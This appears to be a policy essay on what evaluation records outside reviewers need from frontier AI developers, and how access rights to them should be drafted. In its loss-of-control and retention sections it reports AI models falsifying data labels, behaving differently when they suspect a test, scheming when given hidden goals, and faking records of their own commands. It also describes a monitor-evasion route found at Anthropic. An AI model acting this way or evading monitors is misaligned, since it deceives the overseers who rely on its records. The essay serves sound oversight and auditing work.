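The ratings are rough, and the middle two, automated AI research and biological risk, are close. Automated AI research ranks higher because outsiders can't observe how a company uses its own models, while anyone with access to a model can hire biologists and run new tests for biological risk. Someone who thinks a pandemic is much more likely than runaway AI research could reasonably reverse their order.

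### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which is lower than its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, covers models that could give someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known weapon.

For known weapons, the most direct evidence is an uplift study, an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public one in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other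 76 to use only the internet. The study ran for 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

Four of the model users (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the others (6.6 per cent). A developer could truthfully summarize this as "no significant difference", and many readers would take it to mean that the models didn't help. But only nine people completed the tasks, and two more successes among the model users would have put their group ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

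The data on individual participants is more informative. Model users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who reaches the last step of a task also counts at all the earlier ones. The researchers put the probability that the models helped people get further at 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that model users succeeded 1.4 times as often on a typical task, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. So these models probably gave novices a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

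Attendance records also matter, because excluding participants can change the result. Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions, 13 of them model users. When the researchers counted all 25 as failures, 68.8 per cent of model users succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Without the 25, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference. Counting everyone is more cautious, because dropping people can undo the balance that random assignment creates. But a developer that reported only one of these results would be choosing whether readers saw a significant effect.

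The chat logs help explain why people failed. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Model users asked for their first materials sooner than the others but asked for the right ones about as often. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, and heavier users did no better at growing cells. A reviewer who wants to know whether the result will hold for a newer model needs to separate the models' errors from the way people used them, because a better model may stop making the mistakes but won't necessarily get people to ask better questions.

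Most of this comes from the published paper, which supports the developers' argument that a good summary can give reviewers much of what they need. However, the paper's data statement lists only the plan and the pre-registration, not the participant-level results or chat logs. Hong and colleagues also lowered the pass mark for virus production after the study ended but before they knew who had been in which group. They had a sensible reason and disclosed it, but few developers' summaries would have room for such a detail. A body reviewing a developer's own uplift study should ask for a table with one row per participant, the chat logs, and a dated list of changes to the plan.

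The trial provides little evidence about the strongest current models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, and it tested novices, whereas the disputed judgements now concern experts. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion, with some uncertainty, about Mythos 5.1 in September, and again about Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

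These three judgements may all be right, but they are hard to compare from outside. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had updated its threshold for novel weapons since the previous risk report, so the November judgement may not have used the same threshold as the June one. MCNAIR, which reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision using only public evidence, noted that the decision depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May.

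To settle a CB-2 judgement, a reviewer would therefore need the experts' sessions with the model, their individual ratings and comments, and the internal documents explaining how the company weighed them. Results from the same expert tasks on successive models would help with Mowshowitz's worry, because a reviewer could at least see how fast the gap was closing. An error in the judgement would affect more than the few organisations approved to use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the generally available Fable is the same underlying model with strong biology and cyber safeguards, so its safety depends on whether those safeguards match what the model can do.

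### Cyberattack

Cyber evaluations usually need less judgement. A program can often check whether an agent broke into a test system, and a reviewer with access to the model can repeat the attempt. Publishing the details is dangerous mainly while the flaws the agent exploited remain unpatched. Cyberattacks can cause severe damage, but defenders can repair many systems afterwards, whereas the harm from a pandemic can't be undone.

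A summary can still mislead about what the developer measured. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page, compares models from several companies on a cyber benchmark called CyScenarioBench. According to a footnote, each lab's scores come from different tasks, so a higher score may only reflect easier tasks. Most scores for Fable also come from runs with the safeguards on, which may lower them. Anthropic discloses both points, but a reader would need the task lists and run settings to correct for them.

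For capability claims, the useful records are the transcripts, the settings and budget of each run, and a description of the target systems. The hardest part is judging from a test network how an agent would perform on a real one that people are defending. A reviewer can check how strong the simulated defences were and whether the agent needed hints, but the implications for a real company or power grid remain a matter of opinion.

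When a developer has already conceded the hacking capability, as OpenAI has with GPT-6 Astra, reviewers have little reason to check the hacking scores. The important question is whether the safeguards hold. To answer it, reviewers need the record of attempts to bypass the safeguards, including the successful ones, and figures on how much harmful use the developer's filters miss. A developer can't publish much of this without helping attackers, so the case for confidential access is about as strong here as in biology.

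### Loss of control

Loss of control covers cases in which a model acts against the people responsible for it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) focuses on whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Apollo argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence in order to continue safely:

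1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

The tests in a system card bear mainly on the claim about evaluations, and evaluation awareness is making that claim harder to support. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, which collects its findings on individual models, reports that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, against 36 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41 to 51 per cent of samples, however, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo had three days with a near-final version and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. It concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence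 about Astra's alignment either way. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, complains more generally that outside evaluators lack the time and model access to test rigorously.

Anthropic reports on the same problem in its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. By Anthropic's definition, a score that high means that the model's internal state links the awareness to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The audit overstates the model's safety if the model behaved better because it suspected a test, but is still sound if the model would have made equally safe choices anyway. Reviewers could try to determine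 which is true from the transcripts and internal readings, but not from the percentage alone.

Developers can also make their tests more realistic. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) describes tests at Google in which Gemini models did coding tasks in the company's research code and had opportunities to misbehave. The models did not scheme unprompted, and they rarely suspected a test. They sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act as agents. Such tests give better evidence than artificial ones, but outsiders can't build or check them without access to the company's internal code.

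To check the claim about training, reviewers need records that no test of the finished model can replace. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a problem may be visible partway through training and hard to see by the end. Apollo wants outsiders to review checkpoints (saved copies of the model from earlier in training), the training data together with the environments and reward signals, and a log of what the developer did when it noticed a problem.

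The log may be the most revealing evidence. A developer who notices that a model has started to cheat can fix the faulty grader that rewarded cheating, or add training examples that discourage the behaviour. Each decision may be reasonable, but after many rounds of adding examples, the developer may have removed the signs of the problem and left the cause. Two models with identical test results could have very different histories, and a reviewer could see the difference only in the log.

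Apollo has a stake in this, since it intends to carry out these assessments itself. It also admits that nobody has yet seen a coherent schemer emerge in real use, so nobody knows how to test for one correctly even with perfect access. A developer may fairly ask why it should reveal some of its most valuable secrets for a test that doesn't exist yet. Apollo suggests that developers start small, by running outside tests on their own checkpoints, or by sharing data from an old training run or from the short stretch between two checkpoints that behave differently. This seems sensible, though it means that access to training records will at first mostly produce better methods, and firm conclusions only later.

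The relevant records for the claims about internal use and detection are logs of what the model did inside the company, the alerts that monitoring systems raised, and tests of how much those systems miss. The model's visible reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence, so a reviewer should not rely on it alone to support the claim about detection.

Even a detailed risk argument leaves a lot to judgement. In its August risk report, Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims: experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and the details of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together, these can support the stronger conclusion if they are independent, but they support it less if the same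 problem, such as models recognising tests, affects two of them. A reviewer would need to see the evidence behind all four to tell how far they overlap.

In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, examining one area for each of the four claims. The pilot should give the first real indication of how useful the extra records are.

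### Automated AI research and internal use

Developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones. This could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to check it, or a flawed model could pass its flaws on to its successors. Either harm could begin before any public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this one of three objections to testing only the final model. The others are evaluation awareness and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use.

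Public evidence on automated AI research is thin and hard to interpret. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research and that the model's progress was on the expected trend. In September, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2026), said in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research, up from under 1 per cent in February. He added that on one task, making the code that trains a small model run faster, Claude's speedup had grown from 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026.

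Both descriptions may be accurate, since a model can lead many routine projects and still be much worse than a good engineer at the difficult ones. How much the 26 per cent figure matters depends on what counts as leading and which research it covers. A mistake about Claude's alignment would be much more serious if that research included choosing the next model's training data than if it consisted of small experiments that a person checks afterwards.

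A reviewer can settle this only with records of actual use, including a sample of the projects behind the percentage, the permissions the model had, the amount of computing it controlled, and how often people changed or rejected its work. If the company relies on a staff survey to estimate the speed-up, the reviewer should see the questions and individual answers, because an average can hide a few teams that have handed nearly all their work to the model. The reviewer also needs the record of the decision to first use the model internally and a list of the systems that monitoring does not cover.

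None of these records resemble a benchmark, and almost all of them are commercially sensitive. Developers have a stronger objection to sharing them than they do with other evidence, because the records would reveal what they are working on as well as how safely they are doing it. But that sensitivity also means outsiders have no other way to find out.

The law is almost the reverse of what the ranking suggests. As Kodama and Chen explain, SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is better than nothing, but if a model's share of research can rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in about seven months, a quarterly summary may be well out of date when it arrives. The summary also contains only what the company chose to assess.

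### When deeper access helps

The ranking shows where to ask for more evidence, but not how much. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this by experiment. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access the auditor had to the model's internals, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large the auditing network was (a proxy for computing power). They then looked for combinations of these resources that gave equally good audits. Where such combinations exist, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another.

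Goyal and colleagues tested how well an auditor could estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, as a regulator might do for a hiring tool. They trained 1,650 small models and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. A gap of 1 would mean the model treated the two groups completely differently. On that scale, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for auditors with 10,000 parameters or more. Using a larger auditor reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large auditor, the model's predictions alone gave an accurate estimate.

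This makes sense because the gap is by definition a difference between outputs. A reviewing body checking such a claim should negotiate for more queries before examining the model's internals. More generally, if anyone with enough queries can measure what a developer claims, the claim ranks low on the judgement test and access to confidential records adds little.

The result changes when the developer may be dishonest. In the manipulation task, the auditor must tell whether the developer reported the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues tested this on 1,500 small models with up to 1,400 queries each, scoring the auditor on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the predictions stayed at about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. Access to the raw score behind each prediction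 added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a bigger auditor rarely helped.

The lie-detection tests used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and between 100 and 3,000 transcripts of honest and dishonest replies. Access to one internal layer raised the auditor's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Making the auditor 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Using only the text of the replies, the auditor scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so an access rule that suits one model may not suit another.

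The auditor scored this high only on the kind of lie it had trained on. With full access and all the data, it averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on new kinds, and on one new kind it did no better than guessing. Extra training data usually made it slightly worse on new kinds, and deeper access sometimes did too, possibly because the auditor had learned the quirks of its training examples. A reviewer with deep access and a detector that works well in the laboratory could easily become overconfident.

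Goyal and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. The models in the fairness and manipulation tasks take five inputs and were trained on synthetic data, so they are very different from frontier models. The lies came from a benchmark where the researchers already knew which replies were false, which a real auditor would not know. Some of the charts show the best of 64 attempts, while a real auditor may get only one. On the other hand, better methods might achieve more with the same resources. The experiments varied access to the model, not to the developer's records. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending the method to internal documentation and deployment logs, which would make it much more relevant to the choice facing reviewers of loss of control and automated AI research.

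## What an access right has to specify

Once a reviewing body knows which records it needs, it has to get its right to them in writing. Loose wording does little harm while the reviewer and developer cooperate, but it matters when the reviewer finds something awkward and the developer's lawyers check how much the company has to hand over. The drafter has to specify the same terms whether the right comes from a statute, a contract or the rules of an industry body.

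### Who holds the right and what triggers it

The simplest option is to give the right to one named organisation. Its staff get to know the developer's systems, and the developer has to vet them only once. But the developer has usually picked the organisation, and Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. The right could instead belong to any organisation that meets published conditions, or to a public body that appoints the reviewer. Either would make such shopping harder, but the developer would have to let in people it didn't choose.

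If the right belongs to "a suitably qualified third party" and nobody defines the phrase, the developer will probably decide who is suitable. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would exclude evaluators that frontier companies own or govern, that do other significant business with them, or whose pay depends on what they find.

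Developers worry that reviewers will carry secrets to a competitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders could work inside a company with roughly the access of its own staff, and suggests a waiting period before an evaluator may join a rival. Evaluators under such strong restrictions could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be able to move to a competitor directly.

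An access right also has to specify what event triggers it. Public release is the easiest event to observe, but it comes late, and it never comes for a model that the company only uses internally. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The right can instead apply when something important changes. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest major gains in capability, wider tool access, changes to monitoring or to agents' permissions, and serious incidents. Often only the developer can see that one of these has happened. A duty to notify helps, but a developer that wants to avoid a review can call its new model a minor update. A fixed schedule doesn't depend on such judgements, though it gives the developer time to prepare. Reviews at the developer's discretion are the weakest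 option, since a developer is likely to invite reviewers when it expects good news.

Inspectors of nuclear material, drug factories and restaurant kitchens often arrive unannounced. Surprise visits would be hard to arrange at an AI company that has to vet visitors and issue them with laptops, and they add less when the evidence is difficult to tidy up in advance. For stored evaluation records, it would be sensible to give reviewers access when a model is first used internally and whenever a result is published, and to let them request access at least once a quarter regardless.

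### Which records it covers

A drafter can list the records, promise access to whatever is "relevant", or promise the reviewer the same access as an insider. Lists are precise but go out of date. "Relevant" covers everything in principle but leads to an argument about each file. Insider access avoids both problems if the agreement specifies which insider, since "employee-level access" could also mean the access given to a new recruit in marketing. AI Evaluator Forum's signatories define the insider as a senior employee who carries out comparable risk assessments, and they make an exception for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

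Drafters can copy from three published schemes. The January 2026 taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues sets three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, by how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion. The embedded-assessment paper provides a long list of records, not divided into levels, for reviewers to draw on according to the scope of the review.

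| Scheme and level | The developer's evaluation records | What else the reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Statements about internal tests, including conflicting results and elicitation | Queries to the model, including a version without safety training; its written reasoning; performance figures for safeguards |
| AL2 | A detailed description of the methods | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling settings |
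| AL3 | Full internal reports, transcripts, results of safeguard tests | The model's internals, a breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds |
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company supplies | Mainly evidence about one system |
| AAL-2 | More non-public material, with less reliance on the company's statements | Evidence about risks across the company |
| AAL-3 | Enough to take few assumptions for granted | The full range of relevant systems and processes |
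| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out serious deception by the company | The full range of relevant systems and processes |
| Embedded assessment | Transcripts, elicitation logs, assessment results, decision records, safety cases, unredacted reports | Live systems, interviews, agent logs, incident reports, board minutes |

Under the January taxonomy, a reviewer sees no transcripts of the developer's own tests until AL3. A contract that specifies only "AL2 access" therefore gives the reviewer a good description of the test but no transcripts to check it against. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies and describe AL3 as experimental, largely because it involves giving access to the model's internals. But a reviewer checking whether a grader marked a biology test correctly needs the transcripts but not the internals. Charnock and colleagues allow a company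 to mix levels, so a contract can specify AL3 records with AL1 model access.

With AALs, the parties instead choose how much confidence they want, and access follows in proportion. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. An AAL is useful for telling the public how far to trust an audit, but it is less useful as a contract term. Two lawyers could easily disagree about which files AAL-2 requires, so the drafter should still list them.

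The embedded-assessment list comes closest to what a drafter needs. It includes the elicitation logs and the records of how the company decides that a model is safe to use internally, neither of which is in AL3. However, the paper focuses on how companies use and oversee AI agents internally, so for a biological evaluation the drafter would have to add the answer key, each expert's ratings, and each participant's results from any uplift study.

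Any list of records that reviewers can access should define them by the activity they describe, not by the system that stored them. OpenAI reported that its monitors missed less than 0.1 per cent of traffic, but Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that its monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. Reviewers with a right to "all monitoring records" would have received nothing from those monitors about these tests, but a right to the records of every test run would have covered them.

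### Building the scope around claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising reviews around specific safety claims that the developer makes and the reviewer tries to verify or falsify. For scheming, the obvious candidates are the four claims about training, evaluations, internal use and detection that Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence.

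If a developer claims that its model never attempted to subvert the developer's controls during internal use, the reviewer has no reason to read pricing plans or research notes on a model that hasn't been trained yet. But the claim covers every internal run, so selected transcripts of good behavior aren't enough to verify it. The reviewer needs to know everywhere the model ran, which runs the monitors covered, and how often the monitors miss subversion attempts.

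So the claim limits the subject, and the reviewer decides what evidence could prove it wrong. In a contract, this could work in four steps:

1. The developer states the claim precisely, with the version of the model, the date and any threshold.
2. The reviewer writes down what would show the claim to be false.
3. Any record that could contain such evidence falls within the scope.
4. The reviewer reports whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is too weak to tell.

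Suppose a developer claims that a model scores below 40 per cent on a test of laboratory protocols even after serious elicitation. The claim would be false if the model had reached 40 per cent under settings the developer later dropped, or if it fell short only because the grader rejected correct answers. The access right therefore has to cover the discarded runs and the grader's decisions, whether or not the developer considers them relevant, but not the company's other products.

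The weak point is the wording of the claim. "We found no evidence that the model can do this" can be true even if the company hardly looked. A developer can also claim only what it is sure of and omit the rest. The contract should therefore set the required claims in advance, much like Apollo's four claims about scheming, and treat every safety conclusion in the system card as a claim open to review.

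Even a good list of claims leaves out problems nobody has thought of. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want embedded assessments to reveal "unknown unknowns" eventually, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as issues emerge. A reviewer who finds something alarming should be able to ask for records outside the agreed claims, and the developer should be entitled to a reason. Without this right, the reviewer may have to ignore the most important finding of the review.

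### Sample, deadline and form of access

The reviewer should choose which transcripts to read, from an index that lists every run with its date, purpose, model version, settings, status and score. A developer that offers "representative transcripts" keeps that choice for itself, perhaps without meaning to. A random sample lets the reviewer estimate how common a fault is, but it is likely to miss rare ones. If one run in a thousand shows the model doing something dangerous, a random sample of 60 runs has only about a 6 per cent chance of including such a run. The reviewer therefore also needs to be able to pick specific runs, such as those with the highest scores, those that stopped early and those that a monitor flagged.

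Full access avoids the problem of selection, but it can leave reviewers with a large volume of records to analyse. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They delegated much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and spent about $400,000 on model use. An agreement that grants full access should specify whether the reviewer may run software over the records on the developer's systems, and who pays.

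An access right has to set two time limits, one for the developer to produce the records and one for the reviewer to study them. The phrase "in a timely manner" sets neither. The EU Code's minimum of 20 business days for most model evaluations is a reasonable starting point for the reviewer's time, although the January taxonomy reports that outside evaluators got only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The reviewer's time should start when the developer has delivered the complete index and the first records the reviewer chose. Otherwise the developer can use up most of it by sending the files in instalments.

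Longer reviews take more staff time, and the developer may keep changing the model during the review and release something different from what the reviewer studied. The agreement can require the developer to identify the reviewed version and list later changes. It can also cover extensions, since METR and Redwood could make their return visits to OpenAI only because the company agreed to them.

Copies are the most convenient form of access for reviewers and the riskiest for developers, particularly in biology. Remote viewing reduces the risk somewhat. Developers are best protected when reviewers work on the premises with company equipment. Good precedents include European Central Bank inspections, where inspectors get lockable offices and read-only access to a bank's systems, and US patent cases, where experts read source code on the owner's secured computers and take no copies away. Charnock,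 Williams and colleagues argue that such controls let developers give access to more material than they could safely send over the internet.

Reviewers working on site also learn things that a file transfer doesn't reveal. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. METR found that changing one software setting disguised where an agent's traffic came from, so the monitors no longer covered it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

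The drafter should require records that the reviewer can search with their own tools, because "access" alone can mean an hour of screen-sharing. For material too sensitive to show directly, Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse it. This may sometimes be the best available compromise, but the reviewer is then relying on a summary again, so they should at least be able to check part of it against the originals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators also need access to a model's internals when the model can recognise tests, because some of that recognition may not appear in its written reasoning. This argument is strong for alignment reviews but much weaker for checking a score on a biology test.

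### Interviews and reruns

Staff know things that are never written down, such as why a colleague dropped a test halfway through. Written questions take little effort and leave a clear record, but a lawyer has usually edited the answers. AI Evaluator Forum's signatories ask for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Developers reasonably fear that employees will accidentally disclose trade secrets or share grievances they have never raised with management. Even in these conversations, employees may hold back if they expect to suffer for being frank.

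A promise to make "appropriate personnel" available lets the company send its policy team. The reviewer should be able to request people by what they did, such as designing, running or grading the test, or approving the conclusion. The signatories want evaluators protected from retaliation for unflattering findings. Employees who answer questions honestly need the same protection, and the agreement should provide it explicitly.

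Some disputes, such as whether a model could have done the tasks it refused, can't be settled by reading the records but can be settled by rerunning the evaluation. The developer can repeat the runs to the reviewer's instructions and keep control of the model, or it can let the reviewer run them, which is more independent. METR and Redwood had neither option in the Hugging Face investigation because they could not query the model involved. A developer can easily satisfy a right of "access to the model" by offering the public product, including its safeguards and later updates. The agreement should therefore specify the version tested, the same surrounding software and a fixed amount of computing.

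### Retention, completeness and refusal

Records can disappear without anybody trying to hide them. METR and Redwood estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because software environments had reset or runs had ended early. The agents had also learned to fake the record of their own commands, which affected about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. A developer should therefore have a duty to create records as well as keep them, and to keep separate system logs that can expose a false transcript.

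The retention period can be a fixed number of years or run until some time after the model's withdrawal. A longer period is better for the reviewer, but detailed biological transcripts are a target for theft, so the developer should store them securely and eventually delete them. "In accordance with company policy" is poor wording because the company could shorten the period by changing its policy. The retention term should also cover the reviewer's notes. Developers may want to hold these or have them destroyed, which is acceptable after the review but not during a dispute over what the notes show.

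A completeness attestation is a signed statement that the records supplied are all those within the agreed scope. Developers will prefer to attest that they have provided all "material" records "to the best of their knowledge". The first phrase lets them exclude anything they thought unimportant, and the second gives the signatory an incentive not to ask. A better attestation describes how staff checked the index, for instance by comparing it with the computing bills for the same weeks, and lists the gaps they know about. It can't prove that nothing is missing, but it gives a named person a reason to look, and it means that an omission discovered later can be treated as a breach.

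Finally, the agreement has to specify what happens when the developer refuses a request. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that the developer should grant requests for more information by default and explain any refusal to the evaluator. An explanation is much better than silence, but it doesn't give the evaluator the information. They also describe how serious or unresolved findings could go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and in extreme cases to a government body. Refusals could follow the same path, though a board has an interest in protecting its own company's secrets. An outside arbitrator would be more independent, but slower unless the agreement sets a deadline.

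The reviewer can also disclose that the developer refused. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's current pilot at the company. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but argues that the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

The mildest consequence for withholding evidence may be the most useful. The developer can keep the evidence secret, but it can't describe the claim as reviewed or rely on it where the agreement requires a verified result. The reviewer should report the claim as unverified rather than false, since the developer may have had a good reason to withhold the evidence.

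### A model clause and a weak one

Suppose a developer uses a test of virus-related laboratory work to decide whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. A clause for that test might read as follows, with the time limits and quantities open to negotiation.

> (1) The Reviewer and any specialist it appoints may inspect the Records when the Developer first uses the Model internally, when the Developer publishes or changes a result of the Evaluation, and on request once every three months. (2) The Records are every run of the Evaluation on any version of the Model, finished or not and for whatever purpose, with its transcript, settings, system logs and grading; the questions, answer key and scoring code; the data behind any human baseline; and every document in which staff set the threshold or judged whether the Model had crossed it. (3) Within five business days of an event or request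 in (1), the Developer shall supply an index of all runs. The Reviewer shall choose which runs to read and may choose more at any time. (4) The Reviewer may read and search the Records, unredacted, on the Developer's secure systems for 20 business days after receiving the complete index and the first runs it chose. (5) The Reviewer may privately interview anyone who designed, ran, graded or approved the Evaluation, and the Developer shall not penalise anyone for answering. The Developer shall repeat up to 200 runs on the same version of the Model, with settings the Reviewer chooses. (6) The Developer shall record every run and keep the Records, and each version tested, for two years after it withdraws the Model. (7) A named executive shall sign a statement that the index lists every run. The statement shall explain how staff checked the index and what they know to be missing. (8) The Developer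 may withhold a record only if it identifies the record, gives a specific written reason within two business days and offers the nearest safe substitute. An agreed arbitrator shall decide any dispute within ten business days. While the dispute lasts, or if the Developer disobeys the decision, the Developer may not cite the Evaluation as evidence that the Model is below the threshold.

The weak version is shorter and sounds cooperative:

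> On reasonable request, the Developer shall give the Reviewer timely and appropriate access to relevant documentation and representative transcripts from its final evaluation of the released Model, subject to security and confidentiality requirements.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a 40 per cent success rate and runs the test 250 times. The released model succeeds in 22 of 100 runs, and a version without the safety training succeeds in 41 of 100. In an exploratory session, engineers give the version without safety training more time and better tools, and it succeeds in 27 of 50 runs, or 54 per cent. The system card reports 22 per cent and concludes that the model is below the threshold.

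The weak clause covers only the final evaluation of the released model, so the developer can satisfy it with ten representative transcripts from the first group. It can withhold the other 150 runs because they involved a different version, and it doesn't have to disclose that they exist, because the clause doesn't require an index. It can argue that internal emails about the threshold aren't "relevant documentation" for a test result. It can redact the substance of the ten transcripts on security grounds, since almost anything in a virology test is arguably sensitive, and deliver them after the release. It doesn't have to give the reviewer interviews or reruns, and it can delete the exploratory runs under its usual policy without breaching the clause.

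A court might read "appropriate" more generously, and other laws might apply. But the reviewer would have to bring a case about runs it doesn't know exist, and the AI model may be obsolete by the hearing. Under the model clause, the index alone would show 250 runs, and the reviewer could use the scores beside them to decide where to start.

The developer might still be right about the risk. Perhaps the better tools revealed some of the answers, or the 40 per cent threshold was set for a harder version of the test. The reviewer can check this by reading the transcripts and asking the staff, and might well agree with the developer.

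### Cost and proportion

A developer could fairly object that the model clause covers one test, while the company runs dozens. Someone has to build the index and sit with the reviewers, and lawyers have to check documents for personal data and unrelated secrets. Sharing also creates legal exposure. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite a US federal court that ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach, and they warn that voluntary reviews could leave cooperative companies more exposed than those that refuse.

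Reviewers are scarce too. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that outside assessment is not the only way to build confidence in a safety claim. The Forum represents the companies under review, but its point about capacity is hard to dispute. If a reviewing organisation has five qualified biologists and demands every record of every test, it will read most of the records badly.

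Charnock, Williams and colleagues believe the benefits substantially outweigh the costs. They may be right, but they give examples rather than estimates of either. After the Hugging Face incident, the one they cite most often, OpenAI reported that it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It is unknown whether a review would have prevented that. Appointing a liaison and reusing standard contracts would save some time, and much of the preparation resembles what companies already do for new employees.

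The usual answer is to match access to risk. In the January taxonomy, AL1 might suit minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 a significant jump in capability, and AL3 a step change where the decision to deploy depends on the results. This makes sense, but if the developer's own tests determine the model's risk rating, a weak test leads to a light review, which is unlikely to reveal the weakness. The level should depend at least partly on facts that are harder to understate, such as the computing power used in training or whether the developer lets the model work on its successors. Full reviews of a few randomly chosen models that are supposedly low-risk would also give developers less reason to aim for a lower level.

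For every dangerous-capability test, the developer should log runs, keep the logs, produce an index and sign for its completeness. These steps take relatively little work once the developer has automated them, and nobody can do them properly afterwards. Expert reading, interviews and reruns take more work, so the reviewer can save them for results near a threshold or conclusions that rest mainly on judgement.

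## Access under United States federal law

As of December 2026, no AI-specific federal statute gives outside reviewers a standing right to inspect a developer's evaluation records. Federal officials have other ways to obtain these records, and a bill in Congress would give private auditors a broad right to "records".

| Form | Who may demand what | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
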